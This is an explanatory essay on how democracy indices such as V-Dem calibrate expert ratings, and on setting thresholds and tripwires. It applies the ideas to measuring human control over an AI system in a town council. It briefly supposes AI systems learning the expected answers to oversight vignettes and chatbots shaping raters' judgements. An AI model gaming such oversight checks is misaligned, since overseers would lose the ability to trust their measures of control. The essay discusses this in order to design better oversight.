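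## How democracy indices keep expert ratings comparable

A drill can time how long a housing ministry takes to draft a different rent law, but it can't show whether parliament really constrains a minister who relies on an AI system. A parliament that never rejects a bill may be powerless, or ministers may be quietly dropping the bills it would reject. Someone who knows the institution has to judge which is true, and if that person comes to expect less of parliament as it weakens, their rating may never change.

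Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, publishes yearly scores for about 180 countries, mostly going back to 1900. Its research assistants record facts, such as the share of adults who may vote, and outside experts rate the rest. According to a guide from the research network Democratic Erosion (2025), subjective measures are more open to bias, but objective ones may miss kinds of erosion that are hard to measure.

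### Five raters who work alone

V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for each question in each country and year (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*). At least three of the five should normally be nationals or permanent residents of the country. The experts work separately, and V-Dem keeps their names secret, partly because governments have reasons to influence the scores.

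Raters answer narrow questions, such as whether the state kills its political opponents, by choosing one of five written answers, from 0 (systematic killing) to 4 (none). They can still interpret the answers differently, since one person's "somewhat respected" may be another's "mostly respected". A plain average of their scores would make a country look freer just because its raters were lenient.

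V-Dem therefore estimates how strict each rater is. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, assume that every country has a true level on a continuous scale, which raters see imperfectly:

perceived level = true level + error

Each rater has their own cut-offs on that scale, and their rating is the number of cut-offs below the level they perceive. A strict rater has high cut-offs. The model uses all the ratings together to estimate the true levels and each rater's cut-offs and typical error size. It gives more weight to raters whose scores follow the general pattern than to those whose scores look random.

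Comparing raters' strictness is fairly easy within a country, because they score the same years, but much harder between countries. If Swedish experts rate only Sweden and Cambodian experts rate only Cambodia, nobody can tell whether a 3 means the same in both places. About 600 to 700 "bridge coders" help by rating more than one country over a long period, and about 350 others have rated several countries on a single date. Pemstein and colleagues say this is still too little overlap, so V-Dem also uses invented cases.

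### How a vignette exposes a lenient rater

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary case, without a real country or date. Rating it requires no local knowledge, so experts on different countries can rate the same one. V-Dem introduced vignettes in 2015–2016, with 116 for 31 questions, and now has them for nearly every question experts answer. The writers aim each vignette at the border between two answers, where strict and lenient raters are most likely to disagree.

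Suppose an expert rates how far a legislature constrains the government, from 0 to 4. On an underlying scale of 0 to 100, the expert's cut-offs in 2026 are 20, 40, 60 and 80. By 2031 the expert has grown more lenient, and each cut-off has dropped by 20 points. Over the same period, the legislature's actual position on the scale has fallen from 50 to 35. The example ignores random errors.

| Case | True level | Rating in 2026 | Rating in 2031 |
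|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette: legislature questions ministers but never blocks a bill | 30 in both years | 1 | 2 |
| Vignette: legislature often amends bills and sometimes blocks them | 70 in both years | 3 | 4 |
| Real legislature | 50, then 35 | 2 | 2 |

The real legislature's ratings are the same in both years, but the vignettes' ratings rose. The text of the vignettes did not change, so the expert's standards must have. If all the cut-offs moved together, they dropped by between 10 and 30 points. If they dropped by 20, the middle of that range, a 2 now means a level between 20 and 40 instead of between 40 and 60, so the legislature has probably weakened.

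If the other four raters had kept their old standards, they would have given the legislature a 1 in 2031, and the disagreement would have been a warning. If all five had become more lenient together, they would have agreed on a 2 and looked reliable, and only the vignettes would have revealed the change.

V-Dem doesn't yet use vignettes to detect drift in a rater's standards. Its model gives each rater one set of cut-offs for all years, so it can identify a lenient rater but not when that rater became lenient. V-Dem also rewrites vignettes that work badly, and replaced about 20% of the worst performers in 2018. That makes sense for comparing countries, but to detect drift, the same people would have to rate some unchanged vignettes again, preferably after enough time to forget their earlier answers.

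### Raters from different periods

V-Dem has found that raters' standards depend on the period they study. Experts on the years before 1900 tend to give higher scores than experts on later periods, probably because most countries were less democratic before 1900 and experts on those years expect less. Pauly described a similar shifting baseline among fisheries scientists, but V-Dem can compare its raters' scores.

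The historical experts also rate about 20 later years, usually 1900 to 1920, which the modern experts have rated too. Suppose a historical expert's scores for a country average 2.6 over those years and the modern experts' scores average 2.0. V-Dem lowers the historical expert's earlier scores by 0.6 to set the model's starting estimates. The model then adjusts those estimates using the other evidence.

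Newly recruited modern experts may have the opposite problem and judge a country only against its recent past. Since 2020, V-Dem has also asked them to rate the country in 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000. Their scores for recent years have since been closer to those of experts who rated the whole period.

A statistical model can also create a false decline. When Pemstein and colleagues tested a version that started every country near the world average, the Netherlands' score for freedom from political killings dropped in 2013–2014, the only years in which all the remaining raters agreed that there were no killings. The final model starts from each country's own ratings, which removes the drop. This is another reason to archive the raw data.

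### When a decline becomes an episode

V-Dem combines its ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index has five components: elected officials, voting rights, clean elections, freedom of association, and freedom of expression. Half the index is a weighted average of the components and the other half is their product, so a low score on one component reduces how much the others add to the index. If elected officials and voting rights score 1 and the other three score 0.8, the index is 0.68. If freedom of expression then falls to 0.4, the index drops by 0.18 to 0.50, while the weighted average falls by 0.10.

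V-Dem researchers use this index to date episodes of autocratization, meaning sustained moves away from democracy. Under the standard rules of their Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset, an episode begins when the index falls by at least 0.01 in one year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10. It ends if the index rises by 0.03 in a year or by 0.10 over several years, or if five years pass without another yearly fall of at least 0.01.

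Three invented countries illustrate how much the cut-offs matter.

| Decline | Standard rules | Total cut-off lowered to 0.05 | Yearly cut-off lowered to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year for 6 years | Episode, confirmed in year 5 | Episode, confirmed in year 3 | Episode, confirmed in year 5 |
| 0.07 in one year, then stable | No episode | Episode | No episode |
| 0.008 a year for 20 years | No episode | No episode | Episode, confirmed in year 13 |

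The last country loses 0.16 in total, more than the first, but the decline never counts as an episode under the standard rules. This may not matter much for dating coups and power grabs, but it would be a serious flaw in tracking gradual loss of human control. An analyst should therefore also count the total fall from a fixed baseline, however slow. Lowering the yearly cut-off would work less well, because changes that small are often within the margin of error.

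The first country's episode can be confirmed only in its fifth year, but the dataset will then date it from the first year. A list of current episodes therefore always misses some that have already begun.

Results also depend on the period compared. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues found no clear worldwide trend in one-year changes. Between 2012 and 2022, however, the index clearly fell in 32 countries and clearly rose in 11, while more than 100 had no clear change.

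### The 2026 findings

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. For the average person in the world, democracy was back at its 1978 level. This average gives populous countries more weight, which matters because nearly half of all countries were democracies but only 26% of people lived in one. Democracy Without Borders adds that more people lived in closed autocracies than in all democracies combined.

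Nearly a quarter of countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies*. Six of the ten new cases were in Europe and North America, including Italy and the United Kingdom. The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index, which adds civil liberties and checks on the executive to the electoral index, fell by 24% in one year. V-Dem considered American elections largely unaffected so far.

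Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, asks experts several times a year to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025. A yearly index could not have shown the timing of this drop so precisely.

On a single broad scale, each expert decides what a score of 55 means. This matters less if the same people answer every time, because a strict expert who goes from 60 to 48 and a lenient one who goes from 75 to 63 both record a fall of 12 points. But a gradual change in everyone's standards would still distort comparisons over time. Such a change is unlikely to explain a 12-point fall in three months, though a shared change of mood after an election could happen that fast.

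### Whether the experts have become too pessimistic

Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) questioned whether the world was becoming less democratic. It argued that experts who keep reading about democratic decline may start to judge the same events more harshly. If all the experts do this, the change in the average score is the real change plus the change in their shared bias, and V-Dem's model can't separate the two.

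Little and Meng looked instead at facts that need little judgement. If leaders were undermining democracy, their parties should be losing fewer elections, but the rate of losses has shown no clear trend since about 2000. Between 2000 and 2018, incumbents reached the end of their permitted terms 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 cases and succeeded in 34, again with no clear trend. On press freedom, more journalists were in jail but fewer were murdered. Little and Meng accept that democracy has declined in some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, but doubt that it has declined worldwide.

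Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, reply that today's elected leaders mostly weaken courts, the press and civil society, and avoid blatant election fraud. For example, the American score for 2025 fell steeply while elections seemed largely unaffected. Objective facts can also be misleading. Ecuador's president abolished term limits to seek another term, whereas Turkey's president adopted them as part of a change that concentrated power. Little and Meng's combined index would count Turkey's change as an improvement. At least two of the index's 12 indicators are also missing for half of all country-years.

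In their response, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng point out that nobody disputed their election figures. They ask why leaders are not staying in power longer if they have successfully weakened their opponents' rights. Voters may be punishing leaders for trying to weaken those rights, but neither side has established this.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, built democracy scores from observable facts and concluded that backsliding was real. Little and Meng reply that the trend was almost identical to their own, and that the changes were tiny and well within the margin of error.

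V-Dem's researchers have also looked for signs of pessimism in the ratings. Knutsen and colleagues argue that if pessimism affected every country equally, scores should have fallen almost everywhere, but most countries had no clear change. This is good evidence against a large shared bias. A small bias could still lower the world average without producing a clear fall in any one country.

Experts can revise their old scores, but fewer than 1.4% did so for the relevant questions from 2019 onwards, and those who did were not systematically more pessimistic. This is weaker evidence, because experts who have become harsher about the present have little reason to revise their rating for 2012.

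### An experiment with restaurants

In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those active in 2024. Of these experts, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and 68% expected it to decline over the next one.

The researchers asked roughly half of the experts about world democracy before asking about their own country, and asked the rest in the reverse order. If global pessimism affects local judgements, the first group should have rated their own countries more negatively. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the first group averaged 0.31 and the second 0.35. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.02).

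Marquardt and colleagues also asked experts whether restaurants in their country had got better or worse. Thinking about world democracy first made experts more negative about restaurants by 0.08, an effect unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers take the two results to mean that experts can keep world trends separate from their own subject. That is possible, but the interval for democracy includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants. One survey question is also a weaker prompt than years of news coverage.

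The researchers then compared the experts' general views with their V-Dem ratings. In a simulation, replacing the pessimistic experts with equally optimistic ones moved the typical change in a rating from −0.03 to +0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers conclude that pessimism plays a minor role at most. The shift is small on that scale, but the average change these experts had recorded in the same group of indicators from 2012 to 2023 was also only −0.03. The comparison doesn't prove bias, since correctly seeing a decline at home may make experts pessimistic about the world.

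*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* examined 19 waves of Bright Line Watch surveys. Experts who took part more often, had worked for V-Dem, or spoke out about American democracy on Twitter were no more pessimistic than the others. According to the study, this is not a direct test. If every expert had become more pessimistic, comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

Pessimism among raters therefore doesn't explain steep falls in particular countries well, but it could explain part of the small decline in the world average. It could also explain part of a slight drop in ratings of human control across thousands of offices. Those ratings could instead become too high as raters got used to AI and expected less of people.

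Vignettes would only partly resolve this. Because they give every rater the same information, they can reveal a change in raters' standards but not a change in what raters hear about real institutions. If newspapers start reporting every AI mistake, raters may score the vignettes exactly as before and still think that real institutions have got worse.

### Rating human control

The town council could ask five outside experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much its officers constrain the AI system in practice. In 2026 it would write several vignettes and freeze the wording. One might describe officers who can reject any recommendation with a manager's signature, and who have rejected two of the last 900. The experts would rate the vignettes every year along with the real office. The council should keep some vignettes unpublished so that raters and AI systems cannot learn the expected answers.

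It would also need overlapping panels, because experts retire. If the old panel gives the office 2.8 in 2031 and the new panel gives it 2.3 for the same year, the half-point difference comes from the raters. Without the overlap, that difference would look like a loss of control. New raters could also score a sample of case files from 2026, mixed with recent ones and with the dates removed, much as V-Dem asks new experts to rate 1900 and 1925.

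An objective measure, such as the share of planted errors that officers catch, should accompany the ratings. If the rating stays at 3 while the catch rate falls from 50% to 20%, the experts may have lowered their standards, or the officers may have become worse at spotting errors while keeping their power to overrule the system. As with elections and democracy, the two series measure different things, so the council should investigate the gap before deciding which to believe.

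V-Dem's way of combining scores would also suit measures of human control. An officer with full authority but no time has no real control. Averaging the scores for information, time, competence and authority would hide this, but multiplying them would give zero.

### No past to calibrate on

V-Dem's raters have well over a century of real cases to compare. They all place Germany during the Holocaust and Cambodia during its genocide in the lowest category for political killings, which helps fix the bottom of the scale. Nobody has yet seen a ministry or court that has fully passed out of human control, so vignette writers would have to imagine one.

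They might imagine it wrongly. A vignette written in 2026 might describe officers who sign whatever the AI recommends, but by 2035 the greater loss might be that the AI decides which cases officers see. The council would then need new vignettes, but it should keep the old ones and have the same raters score both sets so that it can link the new scale to the old.

The raters may also use AI themselves. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* notes that people who rate democracy often get no source material and rely on their own expertise. A busy rater could easily ask a chatbot for a summary. Suppose four of the council's five experts use the same chatbot, which leaves out the fact that managers punish officers for rejecting recommendations. Those four give the office a 3, but the fifth reads the staff complaints and gives it a 1. A model like V-Dem's assumes that raters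 make mistakes independently, so if this kept happening, it would treat the four as reliable and give the fifth less weight.

An update to the chatbot could also shift all four ratings in the same month. Knutsen and colleagues admit that V-Dem's model probably could not correct for experts all becoming stricter at once, and the same limitation would apply here.

As a partial remedy, the council could count ratings that depend on the same AI system as one opinion. V-Dem's model does something similar when no expert changes a rating for 30 years. It counts the whole period as one observation, because the experts probably made one judgement and did not check each year separately. The council would have to ask raters which AI systems they used, and some might not say. A more dependable check would be to have part of the panel rate the same files on paper, without AI, and publish both sets of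 scores.

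## Setting thresholds before they are reached

Expert ratings and counts of files give the town council numbers, but it still has to decide which values call for action. This is easier to agree on in advance, while nobody's job or contract depends on the answer. The council earlier set a limit of 40% for the share of files that officers read in full, and a tripwire of 60%. It chose both intuitively, although it could have calculated the gap between them.

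The limit depends on harm. Perhaps, below 40%, too few officers would have enough practice to train new ones. The tripwire depends on time, because the share keeps falling while the council works out what to do:

tripwire = limit + (rate of decline × delay before the response takes effect)

Suppose the share is falling by 2 points a quarter. After it crosses the tripwire, it takes one quarter for the next sample to show this, one for the review, one for councillors to agree on a remedy, and three to hire and train officers. The share falls by 12 points over those six quarters, so the tripwire should be set at 52% or higher for the remedy to start working by the time the share reaches 40%.

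That leaves no room for error. A sample of 400 files can easily overstate the share by 5 points, which would justify a tripwire of 57%. If the council samples only once a year, it might take four quarters to notice the crossing instead of one. That would bring the delay to nine quarters, and the tripwire should then be 58% even before any allowance for sampling error.

### When the decline speeds up

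The calculation assumes that the share keeps falling at the same rate, but the share could easily fall faster once an office's experienced staff start to leave.

| Decline after the crossing | Total fall in six quarters | Share when the remedy works (tripwire at 52%) | Tripwire needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2 points a quarter | 12 points | 40% | 52% |
| 2 points, then half a point more each quarter | 19.5 points | 32.5% | 59.5% |
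| Doubles at once to 4 points a quarter | 24 points | 28% | 64% |

In the second case, the share passes the limit in the fifth quarter, while the new officers are still in training. The council's original tripwire of 60% would barely cover that case and would fail in the third case. The council should therefore base its tripwire on the fastest decline it considers plausible, such as the worst at any similar office, rather than its own recent average.

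The delay can grow too. Newcomers might need six quarters of training instead of three if fewer experienced officers are left to teach them. Even at the original 2 points a quarter, the tripwire would then have to be 58%.

### A catch limit that shrinks with the stock

A drawback of a single tripwire is that a small drop, such as from 61% to 59%, can take the response from nothing to a great deal. Fishery managers on the US Pacific coast use a more gradual response called the 40-10 rule. NOAA Fisheries' *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2024), a proposed federal regulation, describes the rule. For many species, managers aim to keep the stock at 40% of its unfished biomass, the weight of fish there would be without fishing. If the stock falls below 40%, they cut the catch limit, and the cut grows as the stock falls further.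 At 10%, the limit is zero. A similar rule for flatfish runs from 25% to 5%.

In a common simplified version, the share of the stock that boats may catch falls in a straight line as the stock shrinks from 40% to 10% of its unfished biomass. The table applies this rule to a stock with an unfished biomass of 100,000 tonnes, from which boats normally take a tenth each year.

| Stock, as a share of unfished biomass | Catch without the rule | Catch under the rule |
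|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |
| 40% | 4,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |
| 30% | 3,000 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes |
| 20% | 2,000 tonnes | 670 tonnes |
| 10% | 1,000 tonnes | 0 |

Managers rarely use the lowest part of the slope, because a stock of any species other than flatfish is legally overfished below 25%, and a separate rebuilding plan then sets its catch.

NAMMCO (2021), an intergovernmental body concerned with whales and seals, describes such a rule as in effect a continuous set of triggers. A stock at 39% brings only a small cut, so fishers have less reason to argue that the true figure is 41%. Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigns for such rules, adds in *Harvest Control Rules* (2016) that agreeing on the response beforehand avoids difficult political negotiations later. The disadvantage is complexity, and California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Harvest Control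 Rules* notes that simple thresholds are easier to run and that managers mostly use the more responsive rules where they have plenty of data.

The council could copy the slope by having officers decide another 5% of applications without the AI system for every percentage point below 60%. At 59% the requirement would be a minor nuisance, but at 50% it would cover half the applications, and at 40% all of them.

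A small cut is also easy to cancel out. In 2023, scientists estimated that shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water fish, was at 39.4% of its unfished level, so the 40-10 rule applied automatically, with a cut of 2% in the simplified version. But catch limits also depend on how much risk managers accept, expressed as the chance that the limit is higher than the stock can bear. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) describes this number as the council's own risk tolerance. The council proposed raising it from 40% to 45% for thornyhead, which on its own would raise the catch limit by about 14%. It wanted to spare the industry and expected the new limit would still prevent overfishing. That may have been reasonable, but the limit would have been higher than if managers had kept the old risk setting and never applied the rule.

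### Whether the stocks recovered

In 2000, the US government declared the Pacific groundfish fishery a disaster. Ten important species had fallen below a quarter of their healthy levels. According to Mongabay's *25 years after disaster declaration, major U.S. fishery makes a comeback* (2026), officials declared the last of them, the slow-growing yelloweye rockfish, rebuilt in October 2025. NOAA had not expected it to recover until 2084.

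The slope of the 40-10 rule contributed little to this impressive recovery, because all ten species were already below the level at which rebuilding plans take over. Managers cut quotas for these species almost to zero, closed nearly 52,000 square kilometres of sea to trawlers, and paid $46 million to remove 91 vessels permanently. About 40% of the fleet sold up or moved to Alaska. The recovery is better evidence for drastic cuts than for the rule's slope, and it also shows how much hardship such cuts cause when they come late.

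Benson, Cooper and Carruthers (2016), in *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries*, tested the 40-10 rule in a simulation. They modelled six types of fish, each starting at 6–12% of its unfished biomass, and ran every policy 300 times for each type. The rule rebuilt the stock at least as fast as a standard US rebuilding plan in 78% of runs for rockfish and 98% for butterfish, with the other four types in between. Many of those runs were ties, and the standard plan was at least as fast as the rule in 36–58% of runs. The rule did well because it closed the fishery while the stock was very low. Catches were smaller at first, but over 40 years they were about as large as under the other policies.

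Real fisheries provide weaker evidence. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* found that groundfish stocks in western North America stayed closer to their targets when the catch rule had a lower limit. But such rules were more common in the US regions, where managers also followed their rules more strictly. In British Columbia, ministers and managers had more discretion. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the lower limit from the effect of stricter compliance.

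A rule can be followed correctly and still trigger restrictions because of a wrong estimate. California's quillback rockfish was declared overfished in December 2023, when scientists put the stock at 14% of its unfished level (The Mendocino Voice, *Feds ease fishing restrictions on quillback rockfish as numbers rebound*, 2025). That estimate came from a 2021 assessment with limited data. After scientists collected new age samples, NOAA Fisheries' *2025 West Coast Groundfish Stock Assessment At-a-Glance* (2025) put the stock at 43.5%, above the target. The estimate rose mainly because scientists had better data, not because there were more fish. The restrictions had also kept boats from catching healthy species that live alongside quillback, and NOAA Fisheries (2025) loosened them in September 2025 to allow more of that catch.

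New England's fishery managers have a more persistent version of this problem. Most groundfish assessments there are inconsistent with earlier ones, which makes any rule based on them harder to apply (Gulf of Maine Research Institute, 2021). If a council plans to restrict its AI system based on one sample, it should first pay for a second sample.

When boats stop catching fish, the remaining fish breed. Switching off a council's AI system does not produce trained planning officers, so a rule for human oversight has to begin its strongest measures while there are still people who can teach new ones.

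### When nobody knows the tipping point

The council set its limit assuming it knew where the harm would become hard to reverse. For most institutions, nobody knows where that point is, or even whether there is a tipping point beyond which a decline keeps itself going.

A tipping point is possible in theory. Acemoglu et al. (2026) modelled a society in which people's own learning adds to a common stock of general knowledge. Accurate AI advice helps each person but gives them less reason to learn. In the model, if the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort enough in response, general knowledge eventually disappears even though the advice remains good. According to an MIT summary, welfare is highest at a moderate level of AI accuracy. The model gives a reason to look for a tipping point, but it can't be used to locate one in a real ministry.

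Ecologists have tried to detect tipping points by looking for critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears the tipping point. Suppose one busy week at the planning office lowers the share of files read by 10 percentage points. In a healthy office, the shortfall halves each week, so after four weeks the share is only 0.6 points below normal. In a fragile office, the shortfall shrinks by only a tenth each week, so after four weeks the share is still 6.6 points below normal.

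The slower recovery leaves two traces in the data. Each week's reading resembles the last one more closely, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. The readings also swing more widely, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. In the simplest model, each week's deviation from normal is the previous week's multiplied by φ, plus a random shock, and:

variance of the readings = variance of the shocks ÷ (1 − φ²)

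Here φ is also the autocorrelation. It is 0.5 in the healthy office and 0.9 in the fragile one, so identical shocks produce about four times as much variance in the fragile office.

The method has had some successes. Vasilis Dakos and colleagues reported in 2008 that autocorrelation had risen before eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate. In an experiment published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a lake until its food web changed, and found warning signs more than a year ahead.

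These warning signs have performed poorly in wider tests. In 2016, Sarah Burthe and colleagues looked for them in 126 long-term records of marine and freshwater life. They counted correct warnings, abrupt changes that came without warning, and warnings not followed by an abrupt change.

| Sign | Correct warnings | Missed changes | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 9% | 38% | 53% |
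| Rising autocorrelation | 13% | 40% | 47% |

Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out that studying only systems known to have collapsed makes the warning signs of collapse look more reliable than they are, because some systems collapse by chance and their records tend to show what looks like a warning.

I would expect the signs to do no better in offices.

An office that samples its files every month has only 60 readings after five years. If a minister replaces half the staff with software in one decision, there is no gradual warning. An AI system that evens out the workload could make the readings steadier while people lose control. Warning signs would give the council a reason to look closer, but their absence does not justify lowering the tripwire.

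There may also be no tipping point. Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) examined 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change, and rarely detected a threshold. Where damage accumulates without one, people have to set the limit by deciding how much loss is acceptable.

### Planetary boundaries and the charge of arbitrariness

Johan Rockström and colleagues faced the same uncertainty on a much larger scale in 2009, when they proposed limits called planetary boundaries. The limits cover nine environmental processes, including climate change, biodiversity loss and freshwater use. For each process, they estimated a zone of uncertainty in which the risk of serious damage rises, and set the boundary at its cautious end. In later versions, the zone for carbon dioxide runs from 350 to 450 parts per million, so the boundary is 350. The atmospheric level has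 passed 420, which is over the boundary but still inside the zone.

The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group, argued in 2012 that six of the nine planetary boundaries processes have no known global tipping point, so the boundaries set for them are arbitrary. The critics are right that nothing special happens at 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide. But Rockström and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that setting a boundary involves a judgement about risk, and a boundary can be useful even if it doesn't mark a tipping point. The criticism is stronger when people present a chosen number as a scientific discovery.

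Pacific fishery managers avoid this by dividing the work. Scientists estimate how uncertain the stock assessment is, and the fishery council then chooses how much risk to take. The town council could do the same. If its advisers think that oversight becomes hard to restore somewhere between 30% and 50%, a cautious council would set the limit at 50%. With a decline of 2 points a quarter and a delay of six quarters, the tripwire would be 12 points above that limit, at 62%, compared with the 60% the council first chose.

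### Thresholds proposed for AI

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement settles an outcome. The minimum would apply in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. They propose no numbers, but they think the minimum should vary with what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible.

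For a planning committee of seven equal members, one defensible limit is to keep at least four people, so that they can still win a vote if they all agree. Multiplying a rate by a delay is little help here, because people lose seats one at a time and a single replacement can breach the limit. The tripwire therefore has to apply to proposals, and any plan that would leave only four people on the committee should go to review before the AI member takes its seat.

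A minimum of this kind would miss agenda control, since a committee of seven people choosing from an AI system's shortlist would pass easily.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum a person must understand about a task to oversee AI meaningfully in a particular role. The person must be able to find errors in the AI's output, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and refer a case to someone else. Strength in one of these cannot make up for weakness in another, so an officer who spots every planted error but never refers a doubtful case would be below the threshold.

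Lin and colleagues want institutions to check this periodically without AI assistance. A software engineer might have to diagnose a planted bug, and a doctor might have to work through a case without an automated summary. The threshold doesn't require people to do the whole job by hand, which makes it more realistic than a general rule against losing skills. But it has no numerical value, so each institution would have to decide what counts as a pass. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which are one attempt to turn the idea into a test with consequences.

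Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of weakening steadily. They support this mainly by argument. While the AI is working, its work hides what people have forgotten, and the loss appears only when something unusual happens. That is plausible, but a sudden failure can also follow from a gradual loss of understanding. Suppose an office has eight officers who can work without AI and needs five of them in an emergency. If it loses one a year, routine work looks the same throughout, but after the fourth year the office has too few capable officers for an emergency. Their number fell steadily, so counting them would have revealed the problem in advance. If replacing an officer takes two years, the tripwire should be set at seven.

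### Doubts about red lines

Many AI researchers doubt that anyone can draw a good line for automated AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. They defined a red line as a limit whose crossing should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Opinion on red lines was split, and one participant called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Participants said that precise lines tend to drift away from the danger they stand for, and that a vaguer line like "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure. Another participant warned that a line set too early could hold back useful work, and that one set too late would be useless.

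The 25 researchers were not a random sample, and another 157 who were invited did not take part. Still, the difficulty they describe is real, and it matters most when crossing a threshold would shut down a project, because a crude measure could do great damage. A tripwire that only requires a company to hold a review can use a cruder measure. For instance, if the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic passed 40%, reviewers might find that the extra work was harmless, and the false alarm would have taken up a few weeks of staff time.

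Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, and five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. One wanted mandatory reporting so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed. Any threshold needs reporting to work, but reporting alone leaves the decision about whether to act until after bad news arrives, when the people who would have to slow down have the most to lose.

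Governments have not agreed on thresholds either. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no common risk limits.

### Decline above the line

A threshold can also make everything above it look permitted. The ecologist William Schlesinger objected to planetary boundaries on these grounds in 2009, arguing that management by thresholds allows slow, diffuse damage to continue almost indefinitely. With a tripwire at 60%, the council's officers could go from reading 80% of files to 61% without anyone having to explain the drop.

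Fishery managers have used the room above a threshold this way. Rex sole, a Pacific flatfish, was at 76% of its unfished level in 2023, far above its target of 25%. NOAA Fisheries therefore proposed accepting more risk and allowing a larger catch, partly because the stock was not expected to fall below the target within ten years. The change probably didn't affect the fish, because boats were catching so little of the allowance. Fishery managers also openly aim to reduce stocks to a productive level, whereas no council has chosen 61% as the right amount of reading.

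Graded bands reduce the problem by requiring a small response to a small decline. A trigger based on the rate of change can apply at any level, which fits what Boudreaux told RAND, that the trend matters most.

| Reading | What the council must do |
|---|---|
| A fall of more than 4 points in a year, at any level | Publish an explanation |
| Below 75% | Draw a second sample and publish the likely causes |
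| Below 68% | Test officers without AI, and stop cutting their posts |
| Below 60% | Hold a full review, with power to suspend the system |

If the share fell by 8 points a year, the first rule would apply within a year, long before the share neared 60%. A decline of 3 points a year would never trigger that rule, but the share would fall below 75% before the end of the second year. Together, the two kinds of trigger therefore detect both fast and slow declines, provided that the council measures the bands from a fixed baseline.

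They don't fully remove the objection. Officers could still read 76% of files indefinitely without anyone asking about it, and if the council added a band for every point, staff would spend their time writing explanations that nobody read. Some freedom above the line is also useful. If an office had to justify every fall in the share of files read, its officers would keep reading plans for garden sheds instead of spending that time on the tower block next to a school.

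## What follows when a threshold is crossed

Under the town council's scheme, a full review is due once officers read fewer than 60% of planning files. The rule sets no deadline and doesn't define a full review, so councillors could schedule the review for next spring, or hold a short meeting with the software supplier and call that the review.

A fuller rule would make the council's audit committee responsible, and give it two weeks to open the review and three months to report. The committee would have to test officers without the AI system and publish the results. If it missed the deadline, the AI system could not take on any new kind of application until the report appeared.

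If the rule names no body to act, every committee can assume that another will. A deadline and a minimum response make it harder to delay the review or hold it only for show. Publishing the findings lets residents check them against later readings. The last part of the rule is a default, which sets what happens if nobody decides. It matters most when the people responsible disagree or would rather not investigate.

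### Coloured bands at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, has used a system of this kind since 2000. Before that, it put poorly performing plants on a Watch List. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that often criticises the NRC, says in *Reactor Oversight Process* that the old process provided for little beyond observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on the list for nearly eight of the old process's last ten years.

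The NRC's *ROP Framework* explains the replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process. Every quarter, plant operators report performance indicators such as unplanned shutdowns, coolant leaks and results in emergency drills. The NRC gives each reading a colour. Green means the reading is within the expected range, and white means it is outside that range but the plant still meets its safety objectives. Yellow means a small reduction in the safety margin, and red means a significant one. Emergency drills test whether staff make the right decisions in time, and results below 90% are white and those below 70% are yellow.

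Inspectors check the operators' figures and examine what the indicators don't cover. They use the same four colours to grade the problems they find. A table called the Action Matrix then ties each combination of colours to a response. In simplified form, these were the rules in 2015:

| Column | Results | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One white | An extra inspection |
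| 3 | Two whites in the same safety area, or one yellow | A broader extra inspection |
| 4 | Column 3 problems that persist or spread, several yellows, or one red | A long inspection of the plant and its management |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant must shut down |

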